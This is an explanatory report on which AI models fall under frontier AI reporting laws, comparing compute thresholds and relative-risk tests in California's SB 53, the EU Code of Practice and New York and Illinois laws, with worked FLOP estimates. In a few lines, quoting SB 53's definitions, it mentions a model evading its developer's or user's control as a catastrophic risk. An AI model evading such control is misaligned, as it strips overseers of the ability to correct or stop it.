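# Which AI models must report: compute thresholds and relative-risk tests in SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

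## The two tests and the rules that use them

Frontier AI reporting laws require developers of the most capable AI models to disclose the dangers they have found in those models and what they are doing about them. The European Union introduced these duties in its AI Act of 2024. California followed in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI. Each law needs a rule for which models it covers and how much a developer must report on each. Lawmakers have based these rules on two tests, a fixed threshold for the computation used in training and a comparison of the new model with models already released.

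California requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report when it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The report must include summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not relax these requirements if the new model resembles an older one or the developer finds it no more dangerous.

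In the EU, developers can sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for meeting the AI Act's requirements. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires them to send the regulator a report even when they claim that a new model is no riskier than an old one, and the report must justify that claim. If the claim holds for every serious risk the developer has identified, the developer does not have to publish a summary or provide the six-monthly updates otherwise due on its most capable models.

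Such cases are common because developers tend to release models in families. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses the example of a company training Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, the three sizes of Anthropic's Claude, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it has very little work left to do specifically for Sonnet and Haiku.

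### What developers have to report

There are four kinds of reporting duties. The broadest is the duty to publish a safety framework, a standing document in which the developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, which results would require stronger safeguards, and who inside the company is responsible.

Under both SB 53 and the EU Code, a report on each model is due around the time of release. For SB 53, the developer posts a transparency report online. For the EU Code, it sends a Model Report to the European AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The Model Report is more detailed and includes the developer's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, its test results, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

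Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company. These models may include ones that nobody outside has seen. The developer sends the summaries every three months, unless it specifies another reasonable schedule, and the public does not see them.

Finally, incident reports are due after an incident, rather than at a model's release or on a regular schedule. Under California's law, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories of the EU Code have 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

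Governments largely agree on the core of this list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank survey running to June 2026, compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine called for a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differed in which developers, models and harms they covered.

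That divergence concerns scope, meaning which models or developers a reporting duty covers. Depth is how much a covered developer must report, how often, and to whom. Legislatures usually set scope and depth by separate rules. SB 53 bases scope on training compute and much of the depth on the company's revenue, and neither rule depends on how dangerous the model turns out to be. A small firm that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A firm whose group took in more than $500 million in the previous year must also report its risk assessments.

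### A count of operations and a comparison of risks

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, each called an operation, or FLOP (short for floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of operations used to train the model, including any later training that the rule in question counts. This total is easy to confuse with a speed, and CSIS, for example, defines the unit as operations per second. The June 2024 version of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, used both measures. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered certain models above 10^26 operations and separately regulated computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days,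 to perform 10^26 operations.

Under a compute threshold, a duty applies to any model trained with more than a fixed number of operations. Under a relative-risk test, a duty applies, or applies in full, if the model is riskier than a baseline, which is an already released model or set of models and tools.

The argument for a compute threshold is that it lets regulators know which developers to watch before there is a model to test. A developer has to allocate computing resources before a large training run, so it can tell in advance whether the run will cross the threshold. Recital 112 of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, gives this reason. Under the recital, the developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. SB 53 likewise covers a company that has only started training, if it intends to use enough compute.

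SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and to prefer definitions that developers can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold meets the first two aims well but the third less well, since outsiders often have only estimates of the compute used.

Compute is nevertheless a proxy for risk. Lawmakers count it because they expect models trained with more compute to be more capable, and more capable models to be more dangerous, but either expectation can be wrong. Recital 111 of the AI Act (also on Mishcon de Reya's site) allows for this by describing the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve and supplemented with direct measures of capability.

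A relative-risk test compares models directly by the danger they pose. Samwald and colleagues start from the principle that scrutiny, particularly the level of detail in reporting, should be proportionate to the risk, and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still valid. If a company has already shown that one model's risks are acceptable, the regulator will probably learn little from another full investigation of a near-identical model, which also occupies people who could be testing something new.

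However, nobody can complete the comparison in advance. The developer has to choose a baseline, test the new model and judge whether any remaining difference matters. At least at first, it is judging its own product. The result is also only relative, so a model that is no worse than its predecessor can still be dangerous if the predecessor was. The EU Code therefore sets conditions on which models may serve as a baseline.

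SB 53 and the EU both use compute to decide which models are covered, though the EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. The EU then uses a relative-risk comparison to reduce some of the detail required for some of those models. The EU's compute threshold is only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), and the Commission may designate a model that falls below the threshold. Some researchers would also use comparison to decide which internally used models a developer must report on at all.

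### From the 2023 executive order to the state laws

The main instruments appeared within three years.

- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set a federal reporting line at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- June 2024: the EU enacted the AI Act, with its presumption at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, has the same figure.
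- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047.
- July 2025: the Commission published the EU Code of Practice. The signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.
- September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, whose final version adopted California's compute and revenue figures.
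- 2026: Illinois approved S.B. 315, a law of similar structure that also makes evaluation by an outside party compulsory.

The executive order has been revoked, but according to CSIS, its threshold is still the reference point for most of the state bills and also served as a benchmark for the Europeans negotiating the AI Act. When California's legislators considered the same threshold in 2024, no model on the market reached it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) put the most advanced models of that June at roughly a tenth of it, near the European threshold.

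Legislators twice included a comparative test in drafts of SB 1047, which never became law, and dropped it both times. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March 2024 version covered any model above 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. This test compared capability rather than risk, and it widened the bill's scope because a developer who reached the same performance with a fraction of the compute would still have had to comply.

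By June the sponsors had removed the performance clause and added a condition that the training compute cost more than $100 million. The performance clause would have covered ever smaller training runs as methods improved, whereas the cost condition exempts larger runs as computing gets cheaper. If the price of 10^26 operations falls to $50 million, a developer can use twice that many before the bill applies. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, expected the price of 10^26 operations to drop below $100 million within the year, after which the effective threshold would start to rise.

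The other comparison narrowed the scope through a "limited duty exemption". A developer could exempt a model from most of the bill's requirements by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it was no more capable than a model below the threshold that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than another exempt model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because the developer had to make the determination before training the model but could not know its capabilities until afterward. The Assembly committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption.

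The Chamber overstated the problem. A developer who could not decide beforehand could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place, and could claim the exemption later based on tests. But the Chamber did identify the real weakness of using comparison to decide which models are covered, because developers want to know before they spend the money whether a model will be covered. The committee also objected on principle that the bill treated models above a certain amount of compute as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them entirely. For thezvi, the point of the exemption was to excuse false positives, meaning large models that were less capable than others already known to be harmless.

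SB 1047 thus reached Newsom's desk without either comparison, and he attacked it in his veto message for relying on size: "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 asks much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and it drops the condition on training cost, but it covers no model at or below 10^26 operations. In the statute's opening findings, the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

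## How training compute is counted

There are two standard ways to estimate whether a model's training compute crosses 10^25 or 10^26 operations. One starts from the model and its training data, and the other starts from the chips used to train it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, explains both on its methods page, *Estimation*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also explain both and allow developers to use either.

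### Two standard estimates

The first method multiplies three numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments in which it takes in text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter to improve the prediction takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the total is:

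6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This total is above the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

If a developer trains on the same text many times, every pass counts. One model in the European Commission's worked examples was trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. A smaller model can use more compute than a larger one if it is trained on much more text. In the same examples, a model with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10^23 operations because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, while a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens used 7.5 × 10^22.

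For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch counts only those active parameters in the formula. If the 400-billion-parameter model above used 40 billion parameters per token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. An outsider who knew only the overall parameter count would overestimate its compute by a factor of ten.

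The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2.592 million seconds):

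100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

This run just crosses California's threshold, but Epoch puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30% to 50%. At 30%, the same cluster would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in the month, and at 50%, about 1.3 × 10^26. The developer can measure its utilisation, but outsiders usually have to assume a figure, so Epoch prefers the first method when it has the information.

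Chips can perform more operations per second if they use shorter, less precise numbers. The Commission's guidelines count every operation the same at any precision, and SB 53 makes no adjustment for precision either. Switching to less precise numbers to save time therefore does not reduce a developer's count.

### California's running total

Section 22757.11(i) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Under paragraph (2), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the graded results.

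Later training stages can push a model over the threshold. Suppose the developer in the first example, whose model used 3.6 × 10^25 operations, adds 7 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model even though neither stage reached the threshold alone. A developer therefore has to keep a running total, because an upgrade to a released model may be the first version that SB 53 covers.

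The definition does not mention several large uses of compute: generating synthetic data (training material written by an AI model), abandoned training runs, and training a larger model from which the new one learns. It also does not prescribe an estimation method or a margin of error. A developer well above 10^26 operations can ignore these questions, but one at 9 × 10^25 has to choose an interpretation.

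### The European Commission's count

The EU's guidelines answer most of these questions. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 threshold, the developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. For the much lower threshold of 10^23, the developer counts only operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. Above that lower threshold, the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, or images or video from text, as general-purpose.

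Under the broader count, a developer that trains on synthetic data must include the compute used to generate it, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes the compute used to generate data the developer discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the developer counts the compute for all 100. The exemption for public data is practical, because a developer may not be able to tell synthetic text on the internet from other text.

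Another exemption covers distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a larger "parent" model. The developer need not count the compute used to train the parent. Suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion unpublished tokens generated by its own 400-billion-parameter model. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Generating the data takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 × 10^24, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If the developer had generated 20 trillion tokens and discarded half, generation would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations, and the small model would exceed the threshold. Neither total includes the parent's training, even though the small model may owe much of its ability to it.

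The developer may also leave out:

- tests of the finished model, since these do not improve it;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- research that improves the model only through what the staff learn from it.

The research exemption could exclude a lot of compute. The Transformer news article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big AI companies use a lot of their compute on experiments to find the best training methods before they commit to a long run. Two companies could use the same amount of compute to develop a model and report quite different totals, depending on how much went to experiments.

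A developer should make its first estimate before the main training run. If the estimate is below 10^25, it should keep monitoring the total for as long as the model is in use, because the guidelines treat all its later work on the model as part of the same model. This goes somewhat further than Recital 111 of the AI Act, which says the total covers activities that improve the model "prior to deployment".

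Under the guidelines, a developer may report an estimate that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold, and still have met the accuracy rule. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the permitted error is large enough that the true figure could be on the other side of the threshold. The developer must document its assumptions and uncertainties, but the guidelines do not specify what it should do if its range includes the threshold.

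The Commission does not appear to have revised these rules since July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, do not affect how compute is counted. The summary gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the 10^23 criterion it describes is the one from 2025. The AI Office has added answers to common questions, including how the compute thresholds relate to systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Experts and EU governments have also urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold. It had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

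### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose company A trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and releases it for anyone to download, and company B fine-tunes it with another 10^24. Under SB 53, B's version appears to be a frontier model, since the count includes the original training run. But the reporting duties fall on frontier developers, and it is less clear that B is one. Section 22757.11(h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the specifications in subdivision (i), and B itself has used only a hundredth of that amount.

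A's compute probably does not count toward B's total. One could argue that it does, because subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in (i), and paragraph (2) of (i) counts the original run. But that reading gives little weight to the requirement that "the person" has used the compute. It would also make anyone who fine-tuned A's model on a few thousand documents a frontier developer, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

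Under that reading, if A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and B adds 5 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. SB 53 combines the revenues of affiliated companies in its test for large developers, but subdivision (h) has no equivalent wording for compute. It is therefore uncertain whether two subsidiaries of one group could split a training run this way.

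Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with its own duties under the AI Act, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For A's model, which took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10^25. If B used 5 × 10^25, it would have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, but on the narrower reading of SB 53 it would still not be a frontier developer in California.

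The Commission chose a fraction because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number would have caught minor changes to the largest models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission also reasoned that the original developer cannot foresee how such an extensive modification would alter the model's risks. A Commission spokesperson quoted by The Stack said that companies making smaller changes "should not be unduly burdened" with all of the obligations. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

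If B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original is a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. For a model far above the threshold, this substitute is much stricter than the normal rule. B could add up to 4 × 10^25 operations to A's model if it knew the original figure, but only a twelfth as much if it did not. This gives B a reason to ask A for the figure, but A has no similar reason to publish it.

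The one-third rule can also leave a gap when the original model is below 10^25 operations. Suppose A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and B modifies it. If B uses another 4 × 10^24, it becomes the provider of the modified model and must count A's compute as well as its own, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25, over the threshold. If B uses only 2.1 × 10^24, the total still exceeds 10^25, but B has used less than a third of the original compute and so does not normally become the provider. The Commission could close the gap in a particular case, since it describes the one-third rule as indicative and can designate models itself.

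### What outsiders can know

Developers rarely publish their training compute, and the laws do little to change this. SB 53 does not require transparency reports to include it. In the EU, developers report it to the Commission to two significant figures and explain their method.

The public therefore depends on estimates, which vary greatly in quality. Inflection reported the training compute for Inflection-2. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch had little more than comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch inferred a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly from the EU's threshold to California's.

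When even less information is available, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. On models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU's threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch did not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores depend partly on the extra computation they use when answering.

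These are some of Epoch's estimates from mid-2025:

| Model | Estimated operations | Main evidence | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's own figure | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and training data | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Company's comments on cost | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores | Uncertain |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with related models | Uncertain |
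| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, hardware and company statements | Yes |

Epoch AI counts the compute for any pretrained model that a new model is built on, but it records fine-tuning compute separately. California and the EU both include fine-tuning in the total, so a model slightly below a threshold in Epoch's data may be above it in law.

Even so, the estimates are good enough to show that a model had already passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law. xAI had released Grok-3 in February 2025, seven months earlier, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified it as the first model in its data above 10^26. Epoch allows a margin of a factor of three on its most reliable figures, and if its Grok-3 estimate were too high by that much, the model would still have used about 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Brookings' *What is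 California's AI safety law?*, a commentary written after the signing, was therefore wrong to state that no current model met the threshold. Its claim that the threshold was "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs" is further off, because it would put the largest runs at 10^24 operations or fewer, and Epoch estimates that the original GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25.

It is harder to say which other models have crossed California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, but the actual figure would be above it if the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.6. Outsiders also cannot assume that a newer model used more compute than an older one. Epoch AI believes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI, under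 pressure to release it, concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model.

In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch also finds that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Unless that growth has stopped, other developers have probably exceeded Grok 4's total without disclosing enough for anyone to confirm it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a speculative comment on an online forum, estimates from the size of available computing clusters that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may each have used 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. On Epoch's figure for GPT-4, that would be roughly 2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put both models above California's threshold.

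## What California, New York and Illinois require above 10^26 operations

SB 53 requires some reports from every frontier developer, whatever its size, and many more from a large frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. AGORA's copy of the statute contains these reporting duties:

| What the developer reports | Who must report it | When | To whom |
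|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report: website, contact channel, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Every frontier developer | By the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | The public |
| Critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
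| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Large frontier developers | In the transparency report | The public |
| Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |

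The basic transparency report has seven items, none of them about danger. They would fit on one page, and a developer can include them in a model card, the document that companies usually publish with a new model. The framework is much longer and covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must follow it as well as publish it.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns permit, describe what kind of material they removed and why. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

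The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish a transparency report or report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under that section.

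The revenue test counts sales and ignores investment. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sold $200 million of services is not a large frontier developer. A retailer with $600 million in sales becomes one if it trains one frontier model. A company's status can also change between the start of training and release. If its revenue was $400 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026, a model released in December 2026 needs only the basic report, but the same model released in January 2027 also needs the risk summaries.

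### No exemption for a safer model

Suppose a large developer has already reported on a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It then trains a second model from scratch with 1.2 × 10^26, and every test shows that the second is weaker and better protected. SB 53 still requires a transparency report on the second model, with summaries of its risk assessments. The developer must also apply its framework to the second model and report any critical safety incident involving it. No provision lets the developer skip these steps by citing the first model.

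If the developer had stopped training the second model at 9 × 10^25 operations, it would not have to publish a transparency report on that model, even if tests showed that the model was the more dangerous of the two. The statute encourages but does not require incident reports for models at or below the threshold.

An exemption would save developers less under SB 53 than under SB 1047, because SB 53's duties are lighter. Even a large developer mostly has to summarise assessments its own framework already requires, although one that releases many similar models will repeat much of the material.

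The duty to publish a transparency report begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outsiders access mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore use a model internally for a year, and have outside testers examine it, without publishing a transparency report. The framework, incident and internal-use duties would still apply.

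SB 53's whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model. They protect a frontier developer's employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee could report a grave danger from one of the company's smaller models to the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate, even though it has no duty to report on that model.

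### What developers decide for themselves

Risk still affects how much a large developer reports, mainly through decisions that SB 53 leaves to the company. One is whether an update needs a new report. Developers change their models often, and they must report only on a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The statute does not define substantial modification, but a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides what qualifies.

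SB 53 appears to let a company decide whether an update is substantial by the amount of further training, or by whether the model scores materially higher than its predecessor on tests for dangerous capabilities. The second rule would be close to a relative-risk test, with the company's previous model as the baseline. Small frontier developers have to make the same decision, but they do not have to publish a framework explaining it.

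Every new model needs a report, so a developer cannot avoid reporting altogether by defining "substantial modification" narrowly. But the statute has no test for telling a new model from a modified one. If a company heavily retrained a model and released it as a minor update, the Attorney General would have to argue that it was a new model, or that it was a substantial modification under any reasonable reading.

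The developer also sets its own capability thresholds, the levels at which it believes a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers but does not set their levels. Two companies with equally capable models may therefore publish very different reports. A company with a low threshold for help with biological weapons may have to investigate its model at length and summarise the results, while one with a higher threshold may need only a paragraph explaining that its model did not reach it.

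The summaries in the transparency report cover assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. A framework could therefore allow a shorter assessment when a new model closely resembles one the developer has already examined. This comparison could make a California report less detailed, as it does in the EU, but under a rule set by the developer rather than the state. The developer would still have to publish a report.

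A developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Read literally, this requires nothing from a developer that has made no assessment. The framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses and manages these risks, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. That penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since detailed commitments are easier to break.

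### Information available from other AI models

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
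- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". The baseline for comparison therefore contains no foundation models. If a model explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium and a textbook gives the same steps, the developer may disregard the risk from that information. The developer may not disregard it if the only other source is a rival's chatbot, even one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because the term "foundation model" includes models below that threshold.

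Under SB 53, each company has to consider what people could learn without a foundation model. Otherwise, after one company released a model that gave hazardous instructions, a second could argue that its own model added no risk because the instructions were already available. A third could then cite the first two.

The statute does not explain how closely a model's output must match public information to meet the exclusion's "substantially similar form" requirement. A working procedure that a model assembles from scattered public facts probably does not meet it. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, a developer might argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model.

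A developer might also argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to a risk if a released model already offers the same help. This argument is weak for information, because the legislature expressly refused to count foundation models as alternative sources. It is somewhat stronger for actions the model takes, such as carrying out a cyberattack, because the exclusion covers only information.

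### How California set the threshold and can change it

In the summer of 2025, SB 53 covered more developers than the final law does. In July, a California Assembly committee recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, while the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended. According to the California Assembly's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), legislators then addressed opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removing foundation models below the compute threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the tech industry.

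The change in the revenue threshold matters most to mid-sized companies. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million would have been above the earlier threshold. Under the final law, it must publish only the basic facts about its models and does not need a framework, because legislators also limited that duty to large developers.

According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust, by regulation, the bill's definition of a covered developer. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which take effect only if the Legislature passes a new bill.

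Changing the threshold could take a year or more. New California laws ordinarily take effect the following January, and an urgency clause can bring the date forward but needs a two-thirds vote (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If the department recommended a new threshold in January 2027 and the Legislature adopted it that year, it would normally apply from January 2028.

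The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the California Agency Reports register lists further reports each later year. The California Department of Technology asked for public comments on all three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer). Its consultation page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, set a deadline of 1 June 2026 and contains no draft recommendations. The department told respondents not to submit confidential information, so the consultation was unlikely to provide the unpublished training totals needed to count the models near the threshold.

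The department must aim for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development. As the largest training runs grow, that could mean raising the threshold and exempting older models from the law, even if they are no safer than before. But the department must also consider similar thresholds used in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations. If the federal government adopts a definition by law or regulation, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

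The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited coverage but predicts that a fixed threshold will gradually stop matching the capability it was meant to capture. It cites a rate of progress that halves the compute needed for a given capability every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would require 5 × 10^25 by the end of January 2027. The state could lower the threshold to keep covering that capability or raise it to cover only the largest new training runs, but a single threshold could not do both.

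### New York and Illinois

Since New York and Illinois use California's threshold and revenue test, most of their differences from SB 53 concern deadlines and supervision:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
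| Incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule chosen by the developer | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the state | Every three months, or a schedule agreed with the state |
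| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first, $3 million for later ones |

The New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois entries mostly follow an earlier version of the law, the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms the 72-hour deadline in the law as signed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms the yearly audit and notes that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. Both states' laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

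New York's RAISE Act originally used a spending test instead of a revenue test. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, the first version defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. A start-up that spent $400 million on training and earned $50 million would have met the spending test but falls below the revenue test. The change also brings in companies that were previously exempt, such as one with billions in revenue that had spent only $80 million on frontier training.

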